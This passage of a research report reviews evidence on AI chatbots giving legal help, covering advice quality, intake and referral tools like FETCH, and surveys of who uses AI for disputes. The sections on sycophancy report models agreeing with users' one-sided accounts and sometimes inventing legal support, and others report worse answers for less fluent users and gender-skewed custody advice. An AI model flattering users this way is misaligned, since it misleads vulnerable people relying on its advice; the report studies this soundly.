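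Another model played the client in these conversations and answered cooperatively. A frightened tenant might give less helpful answers, so real conversations could go worse. Predicting a Chinese court's decision is also harder than telling someone their deadline, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models answer simple questions.

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, tested how often chatbots give legal advice. They used 65 court cases about people accused of practising law without a licence, covering immigration, family law, foreclosure, bankruptcy and personal injury. They gave 23 models each client's story and three requests for help, and found legal advice in 58.4% of the answers. That figure includes both right and wrong advice, so it isn't an error rate. Newer models gave more advice than older ones.

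To judge quality, four lawyers each read ten of the conversations. In every field, they found that the chatbots hadn't asked for facts a lawyer would need. For example, the chatbots didn't ask about neurological injuries after a car accident, even though clients tend to mention only broken bones or whatever seems most serious to them. The immigration lawyer found lists of forms so incomplete that the authorities might reject the application. Some of these faults came from a small model released in 2023, but the lawyers also criticised current models. Forty conversations are too few to show how common each type of error is.

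### Answers that agree with the user

People also describe a dispute from their own side, and models tend to go along with what a user believes. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* attributes it to training on human ratings, which can reward agreement over accuracy. Sycophancy is easy to detect when a model accepts a user's false statement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) points out that it is harder to measure in personal advice, because people who ask for guidance often make no explicit claim that could be true or false.

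*DLawBench* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing simulated consultations with the court's record of the same case. Models often accepted the client's version without testing it and built a legal case for it, sometimes with invented support. The advice looked professional and answered everything the client had asked, so a grader who saw only the client's side might have rated it highly.

The foreclosure conversations in the study by Escher and colleagues show how this could hurt someone. When homeowners asked how to stop the forced sale of their house, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models suggested options such as filing for bankruptcy, but didn't address whether the owners should try to keep the house. The reviewing lawyer would have started with the owners' finances, because some owners can't afford to keep the house whatever happens. For them, a delay is useful mainly because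 it gives them time to sell at a better price.

The same habit of agreeing could encourage a tenant to fight an eviction she would do better to settle. Bernal and Yuan suspect their Arizona website did this kind of harm. Agreement does less damage to someone who has a good claim but doubts it, like the tenant in Arbel's mould example.

### Can people tell a good answer from a bad one?

Most people can't check a legal answer themselves. In their research survey, *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that this makes errors more dangerous for the public than for lawyers. Escher and colleagues cite earlier findings that people often either don't verify a chatbot's answer or ask a second chatbot to check it.

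In experiments published in 2025, Schneiders and colleagues found that lay people could distinguish a lawyer's advice from an AI's but still favoured the AI's. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts by people who had used AI for real legal problems, cites this work and suggests that people rely on AI advice because it reads like a lawyer's and reassures them. Other Reddit users sometimes flagged errors and challenged overconfident advice, but someone who consults a chatbot alone has nobody to do this.

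Whether people can tell if advice is correct matters more here than whether they can tell who wrote it, but there is much less experimental evidence on the first question. Trust may also depend on what people compare AI with. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, cite research in which users trusted language models less than Google or Wikipedia, but expect this to change.

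Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't teach people how to find them. Of the students John and colleagues surveyed, 81.6% knew that an Indian court could punish someone for submitting invented cases, but 71.1% had no formal training in using AI ethically.

Users may be able to catch some errors by asking the same question again in a new conversation and treating any change in the answer as a warning. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that models were much less likely to be wrong when they kept giving the same answer. Repeating a question won't expose an error that the model makes every time, such as stating an outdated rule it learned thoroughly.

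### Who gets worse answers?

If the quality of an answer depends on how well a person writes, AI will be least helpful to the people who most need free advice. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 models whose weights anyone can download on 190,911 versions of real requests for writing help, rewritten at different levels of English. The least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent. The models mirrored users' vocabulary and the way they organised their thoughts but didn't copy their spelling mistakes, so spelling itself seems to matter little. The gap could be smaller for legal questions, because people who ask for writing help may partly want the model to match their style.

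*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models gave worse answers to people with less education or weaker English, and the worst answers to people with both. All the models tested showed the effect to some degree. These models are several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Evidence on legal questions in languages other than English is thin. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) had lawyers grade four models on 50 questions in Bengali. A small OpenAI model, 4.1 mini, did significantly better than two of the others, so the choice of model mattered. But the study didn't test the same questions in English, so it can't show whether Bengali speakers get worse answers by using their own language.

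Free versions of chatbots often run on smaller models. In the comparison by Escher and colleagues, Anthropic's best paid model, Claude Fable 5, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than its free one, Claude Haiku 4.5. People who don't pay may therefore get more cautious answers, but the comparison doesn't show whether they also get more errors. The models' age may matter more than their price, because Anthropic removed an instruction to avoid legal advice between the two releases.

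#### A parenting test with two names

Answers can also depend on who a person appears to be. Harašta and colleagues described a Czech couple's divorce to four small or older models and asked how the parents should share care of the children. They added one problem at a time, such as alcohol abuse or violence, and attributed it to either parent. In one version the parents were Adam and Eve, and in the other Parent 1 and Parent 2. Each combination ran 20 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the most striking results:

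| What the parent did | Care given to Adam | Care given to Eve | Care given to Parent 1 | Care given to Parent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly hurt the children | 8% | 67% | 3% | 3% |
| Repeatedly hurt the other parent | 27% | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Tightly controlled the children's contacts | 35% | 60% | 37% | 38% |
| Moved the children away without consent | 29% | 70% | 34% | 65% |

When Eve was violent towards Adam, the model gave her about as large a share of care as it would normally give the victim. It may have misread the facts by assuming that the woman was the victim, or given the two shares in the wrong order. The averages don't show which, but either error would mislead a father who relied on the answer.

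Averaged over the nine problems, Claude gave Eve 18 points more care than Adam, compared with 8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4 for GPT-5 nano and 3 for Llama 3.3. Llama's gap was just as large when neutral labels replaced the names, so the names don't explain it. Other details may, such as Eve's parental leave and lower earnings. Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and ran no significance tests, but Claude's differences are too large and too consistent to be noise.

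### Are human advisers more accurate?

The lawyers who criticised the chatbots compared them with good legal practice, but a tenant with no lawyer is choosing between a chatbot and a brief call to a helpline, a relative's advice or no help at all. Nobody knows how often tenants get the law wrong when they rely on those alternatives.

The few figures on human error come from other settings. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested a retrieval tool called STARA on questions about unemployment law in all 50 American states. Its accuracy was first measured at 83%, ahead of the AI tools from the legal publishers Westlaw and Lexis. But many of its apparent mistakes were real provisions that federal agency experts had missed, and correcting for these raised its accuracy to 92%. The experts' answers were therefore wrong or incomplete on about one question in eleven, and perhaps more, since the recheck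 covered only provisions that STARA had found and the experts had not.

Court staff make mistakes too, as Worledge and colleagues found when they audited debt judgments in Los Angeles. Clients' own reports reveal little about how often advisers make mistakes, because people probably don't notice most of them. These findings show that human help isn't error-free, but the tasks are too different to show whether a chatbot is better or worse than a legal aid adviser. To find out, researchers would have to have both advise the same callers, let both ask questions, and have lawyers grade the advice without knowing its source.

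## Can AI decide who needs a lawyer and refer people to one?

AI tools have become good at identifying what kind of legal problem someone has. *That's So FETCH* (Steenhuis, 2025) tested one on 419 real requests to a lawyer referral service in Oregon, and it scored 97%. Choosing who should get one of a legal aid office's few lawyers is harder because it depends on facts that people leave out and on how well each person would manage alone. Researchers have hardly tested AI on this. A person who is correctly referred also has to reach the lawyer. *The Hotline Outcomes Assessment Study* (Pearson and Davis, 2002) found that when American legal hotlines told callers to hire a private lawyer, only 18% did.

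### From the first call to a level of help

Legal aid offices call their first interview with an applicant "intake". Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) describes how it works at the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, a California non-profit where evictions are the most common problem. A tenant walks into a clinic or phones the hotline, where she may spend an hour or more on hold at busy times. An intake worker then asks about her citizenship or immigration status, income, household, where she lives and what kind of problem she has. The office must also check for a conflict of interest, because it can't help her if it already represents her landlord.

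If she passes these checks, the worker asks about the urgency and merits of her case, including when the eviction notice arrived, whether there is a court date and whether anyone in the home has a disability. A landlord who changes the locks without a court order has broken the law, so that alone can move a case to the front. Finally, the worker compares the case with the office's priorities and grant conditions. The office may offer her a lawyer, a place at a clinic, a single advice session or a referral to another organisation.

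The interview can take 20 to 30 minutes, and staff have to apply more than 30 eligibility rules. Ordinary software can check an income limit or a postcode. Other rules require judgment about matters such as whether a repair problem is severe, and they change when a grant ends or a lawyer leaves. Language models are attractive because they can apply the rules as staff wrote them to a tenant's own account of what happened.

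AI systems can also conduct the interview. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a student project to build a phone system for a legal aid group. The system would ask more than 100 questions in English or Spanish and check for conflicts of interest. The group's housing line is open for only part of the week, and many callers hang up before anyone answers. Waiting on hold is already a crude form of triage that favours people who can spend an hour on the phone. As of summer 2026, neither this system nor the course's four other tools was ready for wide release.

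Deciding how much help someone needs is the step with the least evidence. For *Innovating for Access*, Behnke (2026) interviewed legal aid staff, technology vendors and other experts in late 2025. Some organisations were already building AI tools for triage, and others didn't know where to start. RAILS (2026), the AI and law network that gave her a fellowship, describes the goal as better identifying who needs full representation. The tools researchers have tested so far mostly answer easier questions, such as whether someone is eligible or which area of law their problem belongs to.

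### A screening tool for tenants in Missouri

*Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) describes a screening tool built with four legal aid programmes in Missouri. Tenants find it on a legal help website or hear about it while on hold. Ordinary code checks where they live and whether they meet the federal conditions for legal aid. They then describe their problem, and GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, compares the description with the local programme's written rules. They may have to answer up to ten further questions before getting a result, which is either that they probably qualify or that they probably don't. The process takes about five minutes. The result comes with the programme's phone number and a warning that the AI may be wrong.

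To test the tool, Steenhuis and Westermann wrote 16 scenarios with ChatGPT's help and applied three programmes' rules to each, which made 48 cases. They decided in advance that the right first response was to accept 18, refuse 25 and ask a question in 5. GPT-4-turbo's responses matched theirs in 81% of cases. Seven other models' responses matched in 56% to 69%, but the team had refined the tool's instructions using GPT-4-turbo, which gave that model an advantage.

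Most of the mistakes were cautious ones. Over 384 answers, the eight models asked 83 unnecessary questions and wrongly accepted 49 cases, but wrongly refused only 3. Cautious mistakes are better than wrongful refusals in a tool that tenants use before a full interview. However, six of the models correctly refused fewer than half of the cases they should have refused. An office that used one of those six would still have to interview most of the ineligible applicants.

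GPT-4-turbo's errors show why eligibility is difficult to judge. It failed to connect a tenant's support animal with disability discrimination, and it overlooked one programme's rule that it takes deposit disputes only above $300. In two other cases, the model was right and the answer key was wrong. The model's accuracy was 94% with the long, detailed rules of the programme in eastern Missouri and 69% with the list of 12 grounds used by a programme in the middle of the state. With only 16 cases for each programme, one more error would lower a score by 6 points, so the ranking of the programmes is uncertain.

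A supervising attorney from one of the programmes then read 11 simulated conversations. The attorney judged 73% of the results correct, but found that the tool had missed a useful question in 63% of the conversations.

The San Bernardino prototype gave similar results. It agreed with human experts on eligibility in about 90% of 16 invented scenarios and never turned away an eligible person. In one scenario, it summarised a tenant's eviction but left out the mould in her home, which might have given her a claim against the landlord. Both tests were small and used invented tenants. Hagan and Al Haider's students found that their made-up clients were often too generic to stand in for real ones.

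### Real requests in Oregon

Steenhuis's later tool, FETCH, uses requests from real people, with their spelling mistakes and missing details. The Oregon State Bar's referral service gets about 100,000 inquiries a year, and FETCH sorts them into 244 categories. Three inexpensive language models, a keyword search and an older classifier each choose categories for a request. The program counts these choices as votes, giving more weight to the methods that did best on a small sample. It then shows the applicant the two categories with the most votes, or up to three questions if the result is too uncertain.

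Staff had already labelled the 419 requests in the course of their work. FETCH earned a full point if the staff's label was one of its two choices and half a point if it got only the broad area of law right. It scored 97.4%, about the same as OpenAI's more expensive GPT-5 on its own, while keywords alone scored 54.2%. But staff had given about 300 of the requests only one of 15 broad labels, such as family law, so the score is a better measure of whether FETCH can tell family law from debt than of whether it can make finer distinctions. Steenhuis examined the remaining errors and attributed four to the staff. Nobody measured how often two staff members would choose the same label, so FETCH's accuracy can't be fairly compared with theirs.

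Even broad labels can be useful. Justice Connect's *We're building cutting edge AI to identify legal problems* reports that 41% of the Australian charity's online users could not categorise their problem, and that many of those who did chose the wrong category. The charity's classifier was 88% accurate across 12 areas of law, according to Justice Connect's *Bringing AI to the legal help ecosystem with a free licence*. The charity had trained it on more than 11,000 real requests and other samples that volunteer lawyers had labelled. Justice Connect (2026) now puts that collection at nearly 22,000. The 88% can't be compared with FETCH's 97%, because FETCH's scoring allows two guesses and gives half points.

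A label based on someone's opening words can still be wrong. *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026) describes a woman who told a newly qualified lawyer that a voodoo doll was harming her. The lawyer asked more questions, learned that a housemate was threatening the woman with violence, and helped her get a restraining order.

To test whether FETCH could ask such questions, the researchers wrote 200 requests that each left out a fact that should change the category. For example, one applicant has hurt a knee but doesn't mention that it happened while stocking shelves at work, which makes it a workers' compensation claim. FETCH's questions drew out the missing fact in 69% of cases. When they did, the tool reached the expected category 65% of the time, so both steps succeeded in 45% of the 200 cases. The requests were deliberately difficult, so these results are a poor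 guide to ordinary performance. On the other hand, the simulated applicants always supplied the fact when a question touched on it, which real applicants may not do.

FETCH asked the right question in all 20 cases that depended on whether a drink-driving problem belonged to the criminal court or the licensing authority, but in only 2 of the 20 about domestic violence. In one of the domestic violence cases, someone asks how to separate from a partner and doesn't mention that the partner has cut off all access to money. Family law experts recommend asking everyone about violence, whatever they say at first. Steenhuis and Harvey are considering adding that question to the form, which an office could do without AI.

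### Missed cases and false alarms

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a legal aid office and 200 need a lawyer. An AI tool finds 85% of the 200 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 800. All the figures are invented.

| | Needs a lawyer | Can manage with less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags for a lawyer | 170 | 80 | 250 |
| Tool sends to self-help | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

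The tool is right about 890 people, or 89%, but a tool that sent everyone to self-help would be right for 80% of them. Accuracy alone is a poor measure when most applicants belong to one group.

Now suppose the office has lawyers for 100 people. If it drew names at random from all applicants, about 20 of the places would go to people who needed a lawyer. Drawing from the 250 flagged names raises this to 68. If staff also interviewed all 250 and correctly removed the false alarms, all 100 places would go to people who needed a lawyer. Triage can therefore help many more of the people who need a lawyer get one, without adding any lawyers. Even with the interviews, though, 100 people who need a lawyer would go without one, including 30 whom nobody at the office considered.

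The office could make the tool more cautious. If the tool found 95% of those in need and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest, it would miss 10 people instead of 30 but flag 430 instead of 250. Staff would have to interview 180 more people to find the extra 20. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long an interview takes and how badly the 20 would fare alone.

The assumption that a fifth of applicants need a lawyer is plausible. Washington State's Office of Civil Legal Aid (OCLA, 2025) hosts an estimate, apparently about 20 years old, that 25% of households seeking legal help need more than brief assistance, though some of those need only limited help.

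In practice, however, nobody knows which 200 people they are. The person a lawyer would help most may not be the person in the worst position. If a lawyer would raise one tenant's chance of keeping her home from 20% to 30% and another's from 50% to 85%, the first tenant is in more danger, but the lawyer would help the second more than three times as much. Knowing that a case is an eviction doesn't settle whether the tenant needs a lawyer either, because the two Massachusetts eviction trials had such different results.

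An office's records show whom the staff accepted, but not how the people they refused would have done with a lawyer or how their clients would have done without one. A tool trained on these records could copy the staff's choices perfectly, including the bad ones. Trials that offer lawyers at random allow a comparison between people who were offered one and people who weren't, but they have covered only a few kinds of case and a few courts.

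### Who gets missed?

A tool that finds 85% of the people who need a lawyer can still do much worse for some groups than for others. Suppose that 150 of the 200 people who need a lawyer describe their problems clearly, and the tool finds 90% of them. The other 50 write little, have weak English or avoid a painful subject, and the tool finds 70% of them. It finds 170 people in all but misses 15 in each group, so someone in the smaller group is three times as likely to be missed. FETCH's results on domestic violence suggest that such differences are realistic.

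A missed referral also does more harm to people in the smaller group, because the tool sends them to self-help instead. In Pearson and Davis's study, callers with the least education, no income or Spanish as their language had the worst results. The hotlines served Spanish speakers in Spanish, but many still took no action because they hadn't understood the advice.

In Australia, *Law informed* (Mirrlees-Black, 2020) found that callers to Victoria Legal Aid with several vulnerabilities were less likely than others to feel helped, to remember the referral they got or to act on it promptly. The survey covered only 111 people, and few of its results were statistically significant. Stanford Law School (2017) reports that in Alaska, Native American clients with divorce cases found legal advice about as helpful as others did but followed it less often. Measuring only satisfaction would have missed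 this difference.

The Missouri tool's safeguard is a warning and a phone number, so it depends on applicants who get the wrong answer to call the office and argue. Oregon's referral form also puts a phone number on every screen. A confident applicant can call, but these safeguards probably work least well for people who already doubt that anyone will help them.

#### What human review can correct

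San Bernardino's lawyers insisted that only a person should refuse an applicant. When a fictional client earned slightly too much to qualify but had a disability that might allow an exception, the prototype passed the case to staff. This rule prevents wrongful refusals, as long as the office has enough staff to read the cases the tool sends them.

In the example, staff who review only the 250 flagged cases will remove false alarms but won't find any of the 30 misses, which are among the cases sent to self-help. If they also read every tenth self-help case, 75 in all, they would find about three of the misses. That would help few people directly, but the office would learn how often the tool misses someone and what those cases have in common.

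A well-written summary can also mislead reviewers. One of the tools in Hagan and Al Haider's course interviewed disabled tenants and drafted letters to their landlords. After a long conversation, the letter could be fluent and professional but leave out a request the tenant had made early on, such as to keep a support animal. A lawyer who read only the letter wouldn't notice the omission. An intake summary can leave out facts in the same way, and if the tool never asked about violence, even the full transcript won't help.

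Reviewers therefore need some information that doesn't depend on the tool's questions. Mirrlees-Black suggests asking callers when their problem began, because people with several vulnerabilities tended to have had their problems for longer. The question takes a few seconds, and the answer could prompt a call from a member of staff.

### What happens after the referral

A referral helps only if the person contacts the service, is accepted and gets the help they need. If 60% of people get through each step, 1,000 referrals lead to 600 contacts, 360 acceptances and 216 people helped, or about 22%.

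In practice, referrals lose more people at some steps than at others. In Missouri, researchers followed 1,235 callers to 2-1-1, a helpline that refers people to food banks, housing assistance and other social services. A month later, 82% had reached at least one of the services, but only 36% had received help. The share who received help was 67% for food and 17% for housing. Most callers had followed up on their referrals, but the services often had nothing to give them. Legal aid may differ, but it also lacks the capacity to help everyone who asks.

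Pearson and Davis provide the most detailed evidence on legal referrals, although it is more than 20 years old. Interviewers phoned 2,034 people three to six months after they had called one of five American hotlines. Experienced legal aid lawyers then read the case files and interview notes and judged whether each client had acted on the advice and got at least part of what they wanted.

| What the hotline did | Cases | Favourable results |
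|---|---|---|
| Wrote a letter, completed a form or made a call for the client | 49 | 69% |
| Advised on dealing with a landlord, creditor or other private party | 263 | 59% |
| Advised on going to court without a lawyer | 303 | 46% |
| Referred the client to another legal service or clinic | 48 | 42% |
| Referred the client to a government agency | 98 | 36% |
| Referred the client to a social service agency | 40 | 30% |
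| Told the client to hire a private lawyer | 128 | 11% |

Some cases appear in more than one row. Hotline staff also chose what to do in each case, so part of the pattern may arise because they wrote letters in the simple cases and referred the difficult ones. The 11% is especially misleading because the reviewing lawyers set aside cases that a private lawyer had handled. It therefore excludes clients who hired a lawyer and won, but counts those who couldn't afford one as failures. The 18% who hired a lawyer is a better measure of what the advice to hire one achieved. Most of the callers who hired a lawyer had done so without the hotline telling them to.

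Few people failed because the advice was bad. In all cases with a known outcome, 6% of clients acted on the advice and lost, while 22% didn't understand it, couldn't follow it, or were too afraid or too busy to try. The interviewers couldn't reach many tenants who had lost their homes, so the housing results are probably too favourable.

A referral can do harm when it replaces advice, as happened at one hotline in Orange County, California. It sent callers with debts to a bankruptcy clinic without first telling them how to deal with the collectors. Only 23% of its consumer cases ended well, compared with 57% to 71% at the other four hotlines. Callers who never reached the clinic got no help. An AI tool could avoid this by explaining the next deadline in the same message as the referral, provided the explanation was correct.

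#### Being sent from one service to another

The Canadian Forum on Civil Justice's *The Advice Maze* uses "referral fatigue" to describe people becoming frustrated and giving up when one referral leads to another. Justice Connect calls these repeated referrals a "referral roundabout". *The Advice Maze* adds that the chance of getting useful advice falls with every adviser a person visits. That is plausible, but part of the fall may occur because people with easy problems stop after the first adviser, so later advisers see harder ones.

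Mirrlees-Black's evidence is more mixed. Almost every caller to Victoria Legal Aid's information line got a referral, and within about a week more than three-quarters had taken some action or were waiting for an appointment. But over the next three months, callers came to value the help less, partly because the services they contacted couldn't do what they had hoped. She warns of a "referral merry-go-round" and of the temptation to refer people on so that someone else has to give them the bad news. An online tool that always has another organisation to suggest could strengthen that temptation.

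A follow-up call may help. In Pearson and Davis's study, callers who heard from the hotline again had better results, though the hotlines may have called back the people who were easiest to help. Atlanta Legal Aid has volunteer lawyers stay in touch with clients after limited help, and Legal Services Corporation's *Collecting Outcome Data on Limited Services* reports that this makes success more likely. Software could follow up with many more people, but texting tenants to check whether they have called a legal clinic won't achieve much if the clinic is full.

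### More places or a longer queue?

Better referral can help more people only if the next service has room for them. In the earlier example of 1,000 referrals, suppose an AI tool books appointments and sends reminders, so that 900 people contact the service instead of 600. If the service still has only 360 places, 216 people get help, as before, and the number turned away rises from 240 to 540. If it has spare places, 324 people could get help.

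Most American legal aid services are at or near capacity. They turn away about half of requests nationally and over 60% in Boston, according to Glover (2025), in *Expanding access to justice with online tools*. An AI phone line that answered every call at once would stop people from hanging up, but the extra applicants would compete for the same lawyers. The queue might become fairer, because people who can't wait on hold would get a chance, but it would also become longer unless the tool freed staff to take more cases.

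Lawyers outside legal aid may have more capacity. A bar referral service like Oregon's mostly sends people to private lawyers, who can often take another paying client. A correct label may be all that people who can pay need to find a lawyer, but it still leaves those who can't pay without one, the same problem that Pearson and Davis found.

The tests of referral portals don't show how often each of these happens. Steenhuis did not measure whether faster referral improved anyone's results, and Justice Connect's 88% also measures labels rather than results. Some people also give up before they finish the portal's questions. Steenhuis and Harvey cite research on court triage tools in which users struggled with legal terms, didn't see why the tool asked about sensitive subjects and sometimes stopped answering. To evaluate a portal properly, researchers would need to record how many people finish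 the form, contact the service, get accepted and receive help. They would also need to count the applicants who lost a place to someone the portal had sent.

A portal could help people even when every service is full. Steenhuis and Westermann hope to extend their tool to compare a tenant's case with the rules of several organisations at once. If it also had current information on which were taking cases, she could learn within minutes that none could take hers. She would still have no lawyer, but she could spend the days before her deadline preparing an answer to the court instead of making phone calls.

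## Who uses AI for legal problems, and who does not?

In a UK survey, about one in six people with a recent legal dispute had asked an AI chatbot about it by the start of 2026. Nearly all of them had also looked for help elsewhere. Chatbot users were younger than other people with disputes, and more often male and employed, so the researchers warn that AI may be widening the justice gap for everyone else. That depends on whether chatbots improve the outcomes of people's disputes, which the survey did not measure.

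### One in six people with a dispute

JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for "help, information, or advice" about it.

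Among people with a dispute, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Legal problems were about equally common at every age, so having more disputes does not explain why young people used chatbots more. The employment difference is harder to interpret because many older people have retired, and JUSTICE does not report whether employed people used chatbots more than others of the same age.

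Everyone on Prolific has a device, an internet connection and enough confidence to fill in online forms for money. The survey therefore missed people who are offline, and the true figure for the UK is probably below 16.3%.

Interviews in the United States suggest that estimates of AI use can depend on how participants are recruited. In autumn 2023, students at Stanford (2024) interviewed 43 people, about half over Zoom and the rest in the lobby of a California family court. People interviewed at the courthouse were more often beginners with AI than those recruited online. Beginners were also more racially diverse than experienced users and more often women. The sample was small and many people have started using chatbots since, but an online panel may still overstate how many people with a court case use AI.

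### What people ask for

Of the 233 chatbot users, 77 shared their conversations. Many were about faulty goods, rented homes or jobs, and others were about divorce, debt, insurance or medical negligence. Legal aid covers few of these problems.

People most often asked the chatbot about their rights and options, such as whether a landlord could keep a deposit. Some wanted to know what happens in court, and several asked for an answer without legal jargon. People also often asked the chatbot to write a complaint, or to make one stronger or friendlier. One person wanted "a script for me to say on the phone" after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a former home.

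Many also wanted reassurance. One person worried about being sacked felt "a little lost and powerless", and another was afraid of going to court. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) warns that seeking reassurance could make the legal advice worse. It cites evidence that chatbots designed to be warm are more likely to reinforce false beliefs, and that the people who sound most vulnerable get the least accurate answers. JUSTICE did not check the chatbots' replies in its own collection.

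Some people already had a lawyer and wanted a second opinion from AI, according to Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*. One pasted in an email from their solicitor and asked for it in "normal person language". Another thought it unprofessional that a solicitor had checked a building's height on Google Maps. A third asked whether a conveyancer, who handles the legal side of a house purchase, should have requested the mortgage money without consent.

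The Reddit posts in *Credible, Not Always Correct* show a similar range of uses. People used AI to draft something in 77% of the 153 accounts, to research the law in 41% and for emotional support in 12%. One landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter that cited the law. People dealing with domestic violence used AI to write calm messages that would be useful as evidence later. Both collections are good evidence of what people try to do with AI, but not of how often it works, because people chose which conversations to share and which stories to post.

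### In addition to other help, or instead of it?

Only 6% of the chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey, about 14 people, relied on AI alone. On average, chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources of help, such as relatives, search engines and government websites, while everyone else drew on 1.9. Even if the 3.7 includes the chatbot, users still averaged 2.7 other sources, more than non-users did. JUSTICE concludes that chatbots supplement other help rather than replacing it.

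That is a fair reading of the totals, but the type of help also differed. Of chatbot users, 33.9% had gone to a solicitor about the dispute, compared with 44.6% of non-users, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance with samples of this size. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have contacted a legal helpline or Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice.

If chatbot users had gone to solicitors as often as non-users did, about 104 of them would have done so instead of 79. The other 25 could be people who used AI instead of a solicitor. But young people may use solicitors less anyway, because they have less money or different disputes, in which case fewer than 25 switched. The number could also be higher, because people who try many sources may have unusually serious problems, and without AI they might have used solicitors more often than non-users did.

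A survey at one moment can't show whether AI replaces lawyers or helps people who would otherwise have had no help. Suppose one tenant reads a government website, asks a chatbot and then decides not to call a solicitor. Another would have done nothing, but the chatbot sends her to the same website. They look identical in the data because both used a chatbot and a website. Researchers would need to follow people through a dispute, or offer an AI tool to some of them at random and see who still goes to a lawyer. JUSTICE plans follow-up interviews, which may at least show the order in which people looked for help.

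Using AI alongside a lawyer can also cost money. In *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026), an American lawyer describes clients who send him 20 pages of AI research when they have one question. If they want him to check every argument, they may pay for the extra hours. According to JUSTICE, British advice services report a similar burden from AI-generated documents, though the evidence is anecdotal.

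### Differences by age, confidence and ethnicity

American figures are higher, but they measure something broader. Davies cites a 2026 survey by Clio, which sells software to law firms. In that survey, nearly one in four US adults had asked AI a legal question, a figure that includes people who were merely curious. The survey also found that 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer, but this measures intention rather than actual use.

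The share of people who use chatbots for legal problems cannot exceed the share who use them at all. About half of American adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* reports that 33% used them two years earlier and that most of the remaining non-users are 50 or older. Differences in legal use may therefore shrink as chatbots spread, though people can use a chatbot for years for everyday tasks such as finding recipes without thinking to ask it about a summons.

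In *AI in Legal Services*, written for the Legal Services Board, Keating and Gosling (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in England and Wales who had used a legal service. They asked respondents how they expected AI to affect legal services, but not whether they had used it for a legal problem. Older people and those with little confidence online were more pessimistic on every measure below.

| Expected AI to make this worse | Everyone | Aged 65 and over | Low digital confidence |
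|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Access, apart from cost | 18% | 29% | 36% |
| Ease of use | 18% | 31% | 37% |
| Clarity about the service and its cost | 29% | 39% | 45% |
| Protection from harm | 34% | 49% | 53% |

Pessimists were still a minority on most of these points. On access, for example, 44% of people with low digital confidence expected an improvement. Ethnic minority respondents were more hopeful than average, and 81% expected AI to make legal services more affordable, compared with 64% of all respondents. Their optimism suggests that reluctance to use AI is not their main obstacle, but it does not show that they get equally good answers.

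Attitudes may also depend on what the AI does. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which Germans saw high risks and little benefit to society in AI that decides legal cases. They may feel differently about a chatbot that only answers their questions.

Neither JUSTICE nor Keating and Gosling compare people by income, disability or first language, which would be more useful for understanding the justice gap than comparing them by age or sex. For now, the best evidence on these groups comes from research into what stops people from using online services or getting legal help in general.

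### Three barriers

#### No device or connection

The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, divides digital exclusion into four parts: access to a device and the internet, the cost of both, the skill to use them, and trust or motivation. It links exclusion to poverty, disability, poor health, low literacy and language barriers. People can also move in and out of exclusion. They may become excluded if their phone breaks, they can't afford data or a neighbour who helps them moves away. Legal problems such as debt and eviction can cause some of these losses, so people may lose their connection when they need it.

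In poorer countries, lack of internet access can prevent most people from directly using even a free chatbot. Only 21.8% of people in Uganda were online in October 2026, according to African Digital Democracy Innovators' *A Bridge Across Uganda's Digital Divide*, which also mentions unreliable electricity and the price of devices.

BarefootLaw, a Ugandan non-profit, tries to reach these people by other means. It provides legal information by phone, radio and community visits, and its lawyers handle individual cases with help from an AI system called Winnie, according to the World Economic Forum's *BarefootLaw*. It also converts shipping containers into solar-powered law centres for rural areas. Devex's *19 local organizations to watch* reports that BarefootLaw launched Winnie in 2019 to deal with about 100 queries a day. At that rate, Winnie would deal with about 36,000 queries a year in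 a country of more than 45 million people.

Even a well-placed law centre may not reach everyone equally. Okello, who works for BarefootLaw in Europe, studied rural women in northern Uganda before chatbots became common. He questions donors' assumption that digital technology easily empowers marginalised people. It isn't clear that rural women gain as much as others when justice services go digital.

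#### Not seeing the problem as legal

Like the Ministry of Justice's survey, an earlier survey of more than 28,000 people in England and Wales found that few people recognised their problem as legal. Only 16% of those with a contentious legal issue did, according to New Law Journal's *Call for more public education on legal issues* (2020). Legal Futures' *Fewer than one in ten people with legal problems see a lawyer* cites an older study by Pleasence and Balmer, which found that people were far more likely to see a lawyer about problems they considered legal. Research for the solicitors' regulator suggests that simple training could help people of low socio-economic status recognise legal problems, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitors “have more positive view of their services” than consumers do*.

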